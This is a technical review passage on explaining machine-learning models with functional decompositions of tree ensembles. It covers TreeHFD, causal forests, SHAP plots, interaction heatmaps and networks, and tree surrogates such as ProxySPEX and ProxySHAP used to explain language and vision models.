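Ferrere and colleagues compared the exact method with TreeHFD on XGBoost models of depth two, with 10,000 simulated cases and up to ten inputs. Both methods reproduced the models perfectly and gave similar main effects. The largest inner product between a term and one of its lower-order terms was below $10^{-15}$ for the exact method and between 0.0002 and 0.009 for TreeHFD. TreeHFD's departure from orthogonality hardly matters for most purposes.

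The exact method has a clearer advantage when many combinations of input values never occur, which violates TreeHFD's assumptions. The decomposition is then not unique, so the algorithm considers building blocks in sequence, from main effects to higher-order interactions, and keeps each one that adds something new on the observed data. If only three of the four combinations of two binary inputs occur, main effects can reproduce any function, so the decomposition contains no interaction. If the two inputs are always equal, the algorithm attributes their effect entirely to whichever comes first in the sequence. Ferrere and colleagues describe this choice as arbitrary and say the data cannot determine it.

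Their results on real data varied widely. Main effects alone almost perfectly reproduced the predictions of a model that identifies poisonous mushrooms from 22 inputs, in 0.3 seconds. They explained only 0.3 percent of the variance for a model that classifies poker hands, as expected, since the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine.

### Treatment effects that differ between people

*Explaining Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Causal Forests and the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Patinier, Bénard and Törnqvist, October 2026) extended TreeHFD to causal forests, which estimate how much a treatment changes each person's outcome. For each person, the forest finds similar people and, among them, divides the covariance of treatment and outcome by the variance of treatment. The forest combines the similarity weights of all its trees before dividing, so the estimate is not a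 sum of trees and TreeHFD cannot decompose it directly.

CausalTreeHFD does the division within each tree and averages the results, which restores the sum. It removes leaves with too few people, because the ratio would be unstable there. Patinier and colleagues proved that the resulting terms converge to those of the true treatment effect under standard conditions, if the estimated density of the inputs also converges. The terms for inputs that do not change the treatment effect then shrink to zero.

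In their first simulation, the treatment raised the outcome by 1 when two of eight independent inputs were both above zero and otherwise had no effect, which is the same function as the AND tree. The effect accounted for less than 3 percent of the outcome's variance, but with 5,000 cases the method explained 91 percent of the variation in the treatment effect. TreeSHAP did equally well because the two decompositions agree when inputs are independent.

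CausalTreeHFD and TreeSHAP differed in a harder test with 20 inputs, pairwise correlations of 0.5 and a treatment effect of $0.5x_1x_2$. With 10,000 cases, both explained about 60 percent of the variation in the treatment effect. For the interaction alone, CausalTreeHFD explained 40 percent of the variance and TreeSHAP explained 35 percent. The correlation between interactions and main effects was 0.07 for CausalTreeHFD and 0.25 for TreeSHAP.

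Patinier and colleagues also analyzed a survey experiment with 13,198 Americans, some of whom were asked about spending on "welfare" and the others about "assistance to the poor". About 48 percent of the first group said the country spends too much, compared with 11 percent of the second. Political views had the largest main effect on this difference, accounting for 52 percent of the summed variance of all terms, followed by party identification with 23 percent. TreeSHAP's interactions had a correlation of up to 0.59 with their main effects, compared with 0.03 for CausalTreeHFD. They report no measure of uncertainty for either result, and they warn of spurious discoveries in small datasets.

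### Is a main effect from correlation a real one?

For the product $x_1x_2$, where the inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the prediction at $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$ is 2. The Hoeffding decomposition splits this into a constant of 0.5, 1.2 for $x_1$ alone, 0 for $x_2$ alone and 0.3 for the interaction. Yet if someone set $x_1$ to 2 for everyone and left $x_2$ unchanged, the average prediction would be 0, below the overall average of 0.5.

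The main effect is useful to someone who wants to learn about the data. People with a high $x_1$ tend to have a high $x_2$, so $x_1$ alone predicts a high outcome. A doctor with only one of two related test results could use this. The main effects also describe the best model without an interaction. When highly correlated inputs make a product hard to tell from a sum of two curves, the Hoeffding decomposition uses the simpler description, the sum. Unlike the observational rule, it gives no effect to an input that the model ignores, even if that input is strongly correlated with others.

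The same main effect would mislead a doctor considering a treatment that changes only the first measurement. It would also differ between hospitals that use the same model. If the correlation were −0.5 in another hospital, the main effect of $x_1$ would have the opposite sign, although the model's prediction for each patient would not change. The doctor needs to know how the prediction changes when only one input changes. Partial dependence and marginal identification describe this, provided that the model is reliable for the new combinations of inputs.

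Computing both decompositions for the same model can show where they differ. In this example, the main effect of $x_1$ is a curve in one decomposition and a constant in the other, so the curve must come from the correlation between the inputs.

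## Pictures of main effects and interactions, and how they are read

A model with 20 inputs has 20 main effects and 190 pairwise interactions, so most users look at plots instead of reading the scores one by one. Some plots leave out interactions, and others show their strength but not their form.

### Bars, curves and surfaces

The oldest display is a bar chart with one bar per input, whose length shows the input's importance. It works for any score that gives each input a single number, such as MDI or permutation importance. Like those scores, it does not separate main effects from interactions.

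A partial dependence curve shows an average that may not describe any single case. For $x_1$ in the AND tree, the curve jumps from 0 to 1/2 at the threshold of 0.5, although the tree never outputs 1/2.

Liu and colleagues looked for interactions using individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, a method from 2015 that draws a separate curve for each case. In the AND tree, half of these curves stay flat at 0 and the other half jump from 0 to 1. The different shapes reveal an interaction, but not which other input is involved.

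An average curve can miss an interaction completely. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on a function that included the product $x_1x_2$, with both inputs uniform between −1 and 1. They plotted the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ using several methods, including partial dependence and averaged SHAP values. All the curves looked the same as they would have without the product.

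The partial dependence surface for a pair of inputs usually appears as a colored map with one input on each axis. If the inputs do not interact, all slices in the same direction have the same shape and differ only in height. This can be hard to see when strong main effects take up most of the color range. Inglis and colleagues suggest subtracting the two single-input curves and plotting the remainder. For the AND tree, this would leave a checkerboard of 1/4 and −1/4.

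### A dot for every case

A SHAP summary plot has one row per input, with one dot per case in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the input's SHAP value for that case. In Lundberg and colleagues' plot for their model of death rates, many medical measurements had long tails to the right, because rare results raised the predicted risk sharply for a few people but no results lowered it as much. A bar chart of average absolute SHAP values would not show this, because a large effect on a few people can have the same average as a small effect on many.

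A SHAP dependence plot shows one input's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Dots at the same horizontal position can have different heights because of interactions. Coloring the dots by a second input shows whether that input explains the spread. The mortality model's plot for blood pressure was colored by age. SHAP interaction values can divide this plot into two, one showing only the interaction with age and the other showing everything else. The heights of a person's dots in these two plots add up to the height of their dot in the original.

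For $x_1$ in the AND tree, the SHAP values calculated earlier put the dots in four bands:

| | $x_2$ low | $x_2$ high |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ low | −1/8 | −3/8 |
| $x_1$ high | 1/8 | 3/8 |

If color represents $x_2$, the color at the bottom on the left side of the plot is at the top on the right. The interaction differs by 1/2 between the two colors, but the vertical gap between them is only 1/4 on each side, because the plot for either input shows only that input's half of the interaction.

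Drawing a line through the middle of the dots and treating the rest as noise can lose much of the model's accuracy. Tan and colleagues measured this loss using a neural network that predicted bicycle rentals with an error of 0.38. Adding up the SHAP values for each case gave an error of 0.37. When they replaced each input's SHAP values with their average at each value of the input, the error rose to 1.02.

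Some of the spread can also come from the path-dependent rule, which produced a false interaction in the additive tree with leaf values 0, 1, 2 and 3 when the inputs were correlated. In that example, the SHAP value of a high $x_2$ is 0.35 when $x_1$ is high and 0.65 when $x_1$ is low. A reader would see two bands and wrongly infer an interaction.

### Heatmaps and networks

In 2021, Inglis and colleagues released vivid, an R package that shows the importance of inputs and their interactions in one picture. Its heatmap has a row and a column for every input. Darker green on the diagonal means greater importance, and darker purple off the diagonal means a stronger interaction, measured by the H-statistic without its denominator. The package places inputs that interact strongly next to each other and moves the highest scores towards the top left.

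The network version shows the same numbers with a circle for each input and a line for each pair. Larger, darker circles mean greater importance, and thicker, darker lines mean stronger interactions.

The greens and purples have separate scales, so comparing a diagonal cell with an off-diagonal one is meaningless. In the AND tree, the permutation importance of each input and the interaction score both equal 1/4, but only the importance is in squared units of the output. Like a bar chart, the diagonal does not show main effects alone.

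A dark purple cell can reflect a spurious interaction, so it needs checking. Inglis and colleagues fitted a random forest to data on 777 American colleges to predict the number of new students. The heatmap showed strong interactions among three inputs: full-time undergraduates, applications received and applicants accepted. But scatter plots showed that the three were highly correlated, and their joint partial dependence surfaces were close to tilted planes, the shape produced by adding straight-line effects with no interaction. The researchers concluded that these interactions were probably spurious.

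For such checks, vivid can draw a grid with surfaces above the diagonal, ICE curves on it and scatter plots below it. It can also hide the parts of each surface outside the range of the data.

A second example used medical records from 858 patients to predict the result of a biopsy for cervical cancer. The strongest interaction in the boosted model was between age and number of pregnancies. On the surface plot, having had many pregnancies was associated with a lower predicted risk in middle-aged patients but a higher risk in younger and older patients.

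The heatmap also showed an interaction between the number of sexual partners and the number of past sexually transmitted diseases. Inglis and colleagues first note that a user who looked only at importance might discard this pair, since both inputs scored low. But they later describe the pair's surface as flat, with no evidence of an interaction.

### Missing lines

A full network with many inputs is unreadable, so vivid can hide the weaker lines. For the cancer model, Inglis and colleagues looked at a histogram of the scores and chose to keep only the pairs with a score above 0.08, which left eight lines. A missing line therefore means that the pair's score was 0.08 or lower, and a slightly different cutoff would have given a different picture.

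An interaction can also be missing because the model never learned it. Earlier research found that having several children raises the risk of cervical cancer, particularly for women with a previous HPV infection. The model showed no interaction between pregnancies and an HPV diagnosis. The researchers suggest this may be because the data contained few positive cases. The cell for an XOR that greedy trees had missed would also be pale.

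Extra lines also don't mean that a model has found more real interactions. For the college data, a nearest-neighbor model, which predicts from the most similar colleges, showed many more moderate interactions than the random forest, but its squared error on test data was more than three times the forest's.

### Chi's network diagram

The diagram that Chi introduced in 2024 separates main effects from interactions, using the XMDI scores from Collaborative Trees. The table explains its marks and gives their values for the AND tree, fitted either with two collaborating trees or with a single tree that splits on $x_1$ first:

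| Mark | Meaning | Two trees | One tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle size | Overall importance: the main effect plus all pairs with that feature | 1/8 for both | 3/16 for $x_1$, 1/8 for $x_2$ |
| Circle color, from red to blue | The main effect's share of overall importance | 1/2 for both | 1/3 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ |
| Line thickness | The pair's score | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| Arrow darkness | The pair's score divided by the overall importance of the feature the arrow points to | 1/2 both ways | 2/3 towards $x_1$, 1 towards $x_2$ |

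A reader of the second version would conclude that $x_2$ acts only through its interaction with $x_1$, although both versions describe the same function.

Size and thickness show amounts, while color and darkness show ratios. An unimportant feature can therefore have a deep blue circle, and a negligible interaction can have a dark arrow. Chi advises looking for circles that are both large and blue, and for lines that are both thick and dark.

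### What decides the sex of a hatchling

Chi's main example concerns animals, mostly reptiles, whose sex depends on the temperature at which their eggs develop. The data cover 874 clutches from 60 species, incubated in temperature-controlled chambers. The model predicts the share of females in each clutch from seven features. The table converts Chi's figures into percentages of the variance in that share:

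| Feature | Overall importance | Main effect | Interaction with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 72.3 | 50.2 | – |
| Species | 35.3 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| Area of origin | 9.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| Incubation period | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Subspecies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Regional management unit | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Temperature amplitude | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The largest circle is temperature, and it is fairly blue. This fits the raw data, in which most species produce more females at higher temperatures. For three of the sea turtles, the share of females follows an S-shaped curve that depends on temperature alone. The thickest line joins temperature and species because temperature affects the sex ratio differently in different species, as it does in two other turtles, *Chelydra serpentina* and *Emys orbicularis*. Biologists already knew this, so the diagram recovered a known interaction.

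The arrow pointing to species in this pair has a ratio of 0.53, which means that more than half of the importance of species comes from its interaction with temperature. It does not mean that temperature affects species.

Ranking the interactions by their ratios can also reverse their order by size. The arrow from temperature to subspecies has a ratio of 0.28 and the arrow from species to temperature has a ratio of 0.26, but the interaction between species and temperature is more than 100 times as large as the one between subspecies and temperature. Similarly, temperature amplitude explains almost nothing but has one of the bluest circles.

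The second strongest interaction is between area and temperature. Chi suggests that area may be a proxy for species, because animals of the same species often come from the same places. The distance correlation between area and species is 0.67, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0 occurs only if two variables are independent. Several species can share an area, which would explain why area scores lower than species. This explanation is plausible, but the diagram alone cannot confirm it. Comparing clutches of the same species from different areas would test it more directly.

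Chi is also unsure about the incubation period, which researchers have less often considered important. Humidity or another uncontrolled condition might affect both incubation length and the sex ratio, or the effect might be noise. Chi, who does not claim expertise in embryo growth, says significance tests are needed. Caution is justified because the incubation period's share of the variance is only 3.4 percent. The model has also probably fitted some noise, since the main effects and interactions together account for about 98 percent of the variance in the training data.

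Tan and colleagues showed in an experiment that the effect of one feature can also appear in the curve for a correlated feature. In the bicycle data, they doubled the number of rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, then retrained their neural network. As expected, the curve for temperature gained a bump in that range. A bump also appeared in the curve for "feeling temperature", which they had not used to change the data but which had a correlation of 0.988 with actual temperature.

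### Two pictures of California house prices

Different decompositions can produce different pictures of the same model. Bénard drew the main effects of longitude and latitude in an XGBoost model of Californian house prices with TreeHFD and TreeSHAP. The TreeHFD curve for longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, while the TreeSHAP dots form a noisy band that largely misses it. TreeHFD also shows that prices are lower in the north and east of the state, a pattern that TreeSHAP attributes mostly to the interaction between longitude and latitude. The correlation between this interaction and the two main effects was about 0.20 for TreeSHAP and 0.05 for TreeHFD.

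The TreeHFD picture is easier to read and matches what people know about Californian prices. At its peak, the curve mainly reflects the Bay Area, where most of the homes at that longitude are. The same longitude also runs through sparsely populated country far to the north, so the peak does not mean that every house along it is expensive. Someone interested in location as a whole might reasonably prefer to see its effect in the interaction, as in Muschalik and colleagues' explanation of a prediction from the same dataset.

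The choice of method does not always matter this much. For bicycle rentals, Bénard found that TreeHFD and TreeSHAP gave similar pictures, although the SHAP values were noisier. Both showed an interaction between hour and day of the week, much like the one Hiabu and colleagues had found in bicycle rentals.

Drawing a curve twice, from separate halves of the data, is a simple way to check whether it is stable. Bénard did this for one input in a superconductor dataset. The two TreeHFD curves agreed, while those from an explainable boosting machine differed.

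### Testing the readers

Tan and colleagues also tested how well people read such plots. They recruited 50 people who had either taken a machine learning course or were doing a PhD in science or engineering. Each person saw one explanation of the neural network for bicycle rentals and answered six questions about it. Among other tasks, they had to rank the features, describe the effect of the hour, predict the result of a change in temperature and find an error in the data.

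The main comparison involved 24 people. About half saw five curves, one per feature, that added up to an approximation of the network. The others saw a decision tree of depth four that used the same five features and was slightly less accurate.

| Result | Five curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
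| Described the morning and late-afternoon peaks | 75% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a temperature change | 33% | 25% |
| Found the error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

Each group had about 12 people, so the result for finding the error is roughly four people against one, which could easily be chance. The difference in describing the peaks is much less likely to be chance. People who saw the tree usually wrote that demand rose until the afternoon or evening and then fell.

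The curves were less useful for exact calculations. In a second comparison, with 14 people and only two features, everyone who saw a small tree correctly calculated the effect of the temperature change, compared with 14 percent of those who saw two curves. A linear equation also worked well for this task, with 83 percent correct, but it did not show the peaks.

The curves were easier to read partly because they left out the interactions. The five-curve explanation had an error of 1.07, compared with 0.38 for the network. Using all the features lowered the error only to 0.98, while adding pairwise interactions lowered it to 0.60. A participant who described the commuting peaks had read the curve correctly but could not have learned from it that weekends might be different.

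In their 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues again asked people to divide credit among the inputs of simple models, this time in 12 scenarios. SHAP values agreed with the consensus in all of them, but Saabas's method did not. This supports SHAP's way of sharing credit, but people who agree with the numbers may still misread a plot of them. Neither study asked participants to interpret a heatmap, a network or a surface that showed an interaction.

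## Trees fitted to explain other models, 2025 to 2026

Tree ensembles can also help explain models that contain no trees. A researcher deletes parts of an input to a large model, records how the output changes, and fits boosted trees to the results. The trees are a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the original, and their main effects and interactions serve as the explanation.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why interactions matter. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem with a clear right answer, and it answered correctly only 8 percent of the time. Individual occurrences of the word "trolley" had the highest SHAP values, but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" hardly changed the predictions. The SPEX method found a strong interaction among two occurrences of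 "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors.

SPEX chooses which features to delete using methods from signal processing, and with 100 features it needs about 20,000 calls to the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor that, unlike SPEX, fits boosted trees and needs about a tenth as many calls.

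### A table of deletions

Suppose a language model rates a 256-word film review as positive or negative. To explain this rating, one makes thousands of copies of the review and replaces a random half of the words in each with a placeholder. Each copy becomes a row in a table. The columns record which words remain, and the target is the model's output, such as the log-odds of a positive rating. Fitting trees to this table is an ordinary regression, and the fitted trees explain only that review.

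The researcher decides which words to delete, and so can make the columns independent even if the words are closely related. This avoids the ambiguity that correlated inputs cause in observational data.

Trees suit this task because one can compute their interactions exactly, without further calls to the large model. They are also good at learning interactions that build on smaller ones, as Tan and colleagues proved for greedy trees. Butler and colleagues found this pattern in a language model and an image-captioning task. They took the largest interactions for a sample of inputs and removed one feature at a time from each. On average, more than 80 percent of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest interactions.

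### ProxySPEX and Fourier coefficients

ProxySPEX describes the surrogate by its Fourier coefficients. If $f(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ remain, the coefficient for a set $T$ is

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}f(S).$$

If the AND tree outputs 1 only when two particular words both remain, the constant is 1/4, each word has a coefficient of −1/4, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/4. Squaring the word and pair coefficients gives variances of 1/16 each, the same as in the functional decomposition.

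The sum has $2^n$ terms, but the algorithm can compute a tree's coefficients by working up from its leaves. At each split, half the sum of the two branches' coefficients gives the coefficients without the split feature, and half their difference gives those with it. In the AND tree, the lower split turns the leaf values 0 and 1 into a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for the second word. Combining these with the zero leaf at the root gives the four values above.

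The number of coefficients in a tree can grow as $4^d$ with its depth $d$, so ProxySPEX keeps only the largest ones. About 200 were enough in the tests. An optional last step re-estimates them by regression on the large model's outputs, if that lowers the cross-validation error.

Butler and colleagues used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ deletions per input, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for a review of 256 words. Their tasks were rating film reviews with DistilBERT, answering questions about texts with small Llama models, and matching images to captions with CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text fit together. The inputs had 60 to 512 features, which were words, sentences or image patches.

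The ProxySPEX paper measures fidelity by the surrogate's $R^2$ on 1,000 new deletions of each input. ProxySPEX scored roughly 15 to 25 percent higher than the LASSO, a sparse linear model without interactions. It matched SPEX's $R^2$ in about a third of the time with DistilBERT and a fifth with CLIP. But boosted trees did poorly on a simulated function made only of five-way interactions, with no smaller ones to build on, which is the same weakness that greedy trees have with XOR.

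The features can also be parts of the model itself. In one experiment they were the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Attention heads pass information between positions in a text. The researchers switched off 5,000 random subsets of heads and measured accuracy on 120 history questions each time, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep. On the remaining 111 questions, the reduced models were more accurate than those whose heads were chosen with the LASSO. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the later layers.

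### Adding up the leaves

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes these interactions directly from the leaves of the fitted trees, without using Fourier coefficients. The Banzhaf value of a feature is its average effect on the output when all subsets of the other features are equally likely. The Shapley value instead makes all subset sizes equally likely.

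A leaf of the surrogate applies when certain features remain and certain others are missing. For a set of features $S$ on the path to the leaf, let $u$ be the number that must be missing. Among the other features on the path, let $a$ be the number that must remain and $b$ the number that must be missing. The leaf, with value $c$, then contributes $(-1)^u\,c\,w$ to the interaction, where

$$w_{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{a+b}}, \qquad w_{\text{Shapley}} = \frac{a!\,b!}{(a+b+1)!}.$$

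Adding up the contributions of all leaves gives the exact interaction in the surrogate. In the AND tree, each word gets 1/2 and the pair gets 1 under both indices. These values are larger than the earlier SHAP values because the baseline is now 0, the output with both words deleted, instead of the average output of 1/4. But when three words must all remain, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values do not add up to the change in output.

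The time to compute one interaction is proportional to the number of nodes in the trees, with no exponential dependence on depth. Thies and colleagues found their method between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast as computing interactions from Fourier coefficients, except for some three-way interactions in shallow trees. Their method also avoids losing accuracy by dropping small coefficients. On one insurance dataset, keeping 99.9 percent of the sum of the squared coefficients still discarded more than 48 percent of the coefficients.

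They tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets, with models including vision transformers, DistilBERT, graph neural networks and TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data. For up to 25 features, they could calculate the exact interactions by evaluating every subset, about 34 million at most. They measured error as the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of the squared exact values. ProxySHAP's error was usually lower than that of ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by several orders of magnitude. KernelSHAP-IQ was sometimes more accurate for pairs among about 30 features when it could call the model many times.

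Two choices in these tests favored ProxySHAP. ProxySPEX normally tunes its trees, but here it used the same default XGBoost settings as ProxySHAP. On the tabular datasets with more than 25 features, the model to be explained was itself a boosted tree ensemble, which another tree ensemble can easily approximate. However, ProxySHAP kept its advantage on the other kinds of model.

The CLIP inputs had about 60 to 72 features, too many to calculate exact values, so the researchers added and removed features in order of estimated importance and measured how quickly the output changed. With 1,000 to 100,000 model calls per input, ProxySHAP balanced quality and computing time better than ProxySPEX or the linear regression designed for this task.

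### Correcting the surrogate

Exact interactions in the surrogate can still be wrong for the original model. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, correct for this. The Shapley values of a sum of two functions are the sums of their Shapley values, so for a model $v$ and a surrogate $f$,

$$\phi_j(v) = \phi_j(f) + \phi_j(v-f).$$

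The method computes the first term exactly from the trees and estimates the second from the surrogate's errors by sampling. If the trees fit well, these errors are small, and so is the sampling noise.

But the trees have already fitted the sampled outputs, so their errors are smaller on those samples than elsewhere, and the correction is too weak. Cross-fitting avoids this bias. It divides the samples into ten parts, fits trees to nine, measures their errors on the tenth, and repeats this for each part. On eight datasets, with 40 calls per feature, the average squared error of Kernel SHAP, the most popular regression method, was 6.5 times that of the corrected Shapley values. Without cross-fitting, the runs were 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast, but the error was typically 1.8 times as large.

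ProxySHAP extends the correction to interactions, where it can make estimates worse. Thies and colleagues proved that the variance of a sampled Shapley interaction among $k \geq 2$ features can grow like $n^{k-1}/m$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of calls. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when $m$ is much larger than $n^{k-1}$, which for triples among 100 features means well above 10,000 calls. In their tests, the correction improved estimates for pairs among up to 90 features when there were enough calls, but it made estimates for triples worse in games with more than 30 features.

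They also found that using the same samples for fitting and correction worked better than splitting them. They split the samples only once, using each for either fitting or correction, so this result doesn't necessarily count against cross-fitting, which uses every sample for both.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Even a perfect surrogate fitted to inputs with deleted features describes how the model responds to those damaged inputs. Most language models saw nothing in training like a review with half its words missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of changes to the input, and requires the model to have been trained to handle such changes. By this standard, methods that delete features fail the second requirement.

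A high $R^2$ on new deletions supports only the first condition, and only for inputs like those in the test. When each of 256 words has an even chance of deletion, almost every copy loses between 100 and 156 words. Such copies provide little evidence about how the model behaves near the complete review. ProxySHAP makes every number of remaining features equally likely, so more of its copies are nearly complete. Butler and colleagues also ran a test that starts from the complete input. Removing the features that the surrogate rated most influential as a group changed the output more than removing the LASSO's choices.

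Deleting parts of an image can make explanations of a model's predictions misleading. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels shifts predictions towards unrelated classes and can make explanations from LIME indistinguishable from random ones. Leaving patches out entirely reduced the problem for vision transformers, which process an image as separate patches. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a brain scan that a model correctly classified as showing a tumor. When they blacked out areas unrelated to the tumor, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumor was still visible. An explanation based on these outputs would give those areas credit for the original prediction.

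They measure this bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class for complete and for damaged inputs. Their correction, MCal, adjusts the model's class scores with a linear formula, fitted so that predictions for damaged inputs match those for complete ones. With two classes, the formula has only six parameters. MCal reduced the bias in tests on medical data with a vision transformer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and XGBoost. On the brain scans, it also improved explanations from LIME and SHAP.

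One objection is that MCal's target is still the original prediction even when a deletion should change it, for instance when the tumor itself is hidden. The resulting explanation also describes the adjusted model, which may differ from the one in use.

### Concepts found in images

In June 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* introduced HCBM, which avoids deletions by fitting trees to descriptions of complete images. CLIP scores each image for a list of concepts, such as "markings and lanes for traffic", and XGBoost predicts the image's class from these scores. The scores are correlated, so HCBM uses TreeHFD to find the effect of each concept. It keeps the concepts whose effects vary most and refits the trees with only those.

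Most earlier models of this kind add up the scores with fixed weights. They can then use irrelevant concepts to make up for effects that are not straight lines. On satellite images, for example, a linear model learned that "streetlights and road signs" make a picture more likely to show a sea or lake. To test for this, the researchers added irrelevant concepts whose scores they had built from those of the original concepts plus noise. The table compares the two approaches with an average of five concepts per class:

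| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, HCBM | Irrelevant share of selected concepts, linear | Irrelevant share, HCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 58% | 68% | 78% | 0% |
| xView | 3 | 91% | 94% | 59% | 0% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 83% | 86% | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC | 45 | 84% | 85% | 42% | 3.5% |
| CUB | 200 | 44% | 40% | 72% | 24% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 41% | 61% | 72% | 3.8% |

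HCBM did worse on CUB, a collection of bird photographs with only 30 images per class, where a simple linear model has an advantage. All these models used only main effects, to keep the number of concepts small. If two concepts interact, the paper suggests adding a new concept to represent the combination.

The trees made the predictions directly in these tests, but the paper also used them as a surrogate for RTMDet, a neural network that finds vehicles, aircraft and boats in overhead images. With five concepts per class, HCBM explained 65 to 76 percent of the variance in the detector's class scores and predicted the same class 90 percent of the time. The linear version explained 40 to 52 percent and matched the detector's class 67 percent of the time. With ten concepts per class, HCBM explained 73 to 80 percent of the variance and matched the class 93 percent of the time.

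Even then, at least a fifth of the variance in the detector's scores remained unexplained, and HCBM does not explain how the detector locates objects. The concept scores are another source of error because CLIP's score for a phrase can contain information about the image's class that the phrase does not express. TreeHFD cannot separate this information from what the phrase does express.
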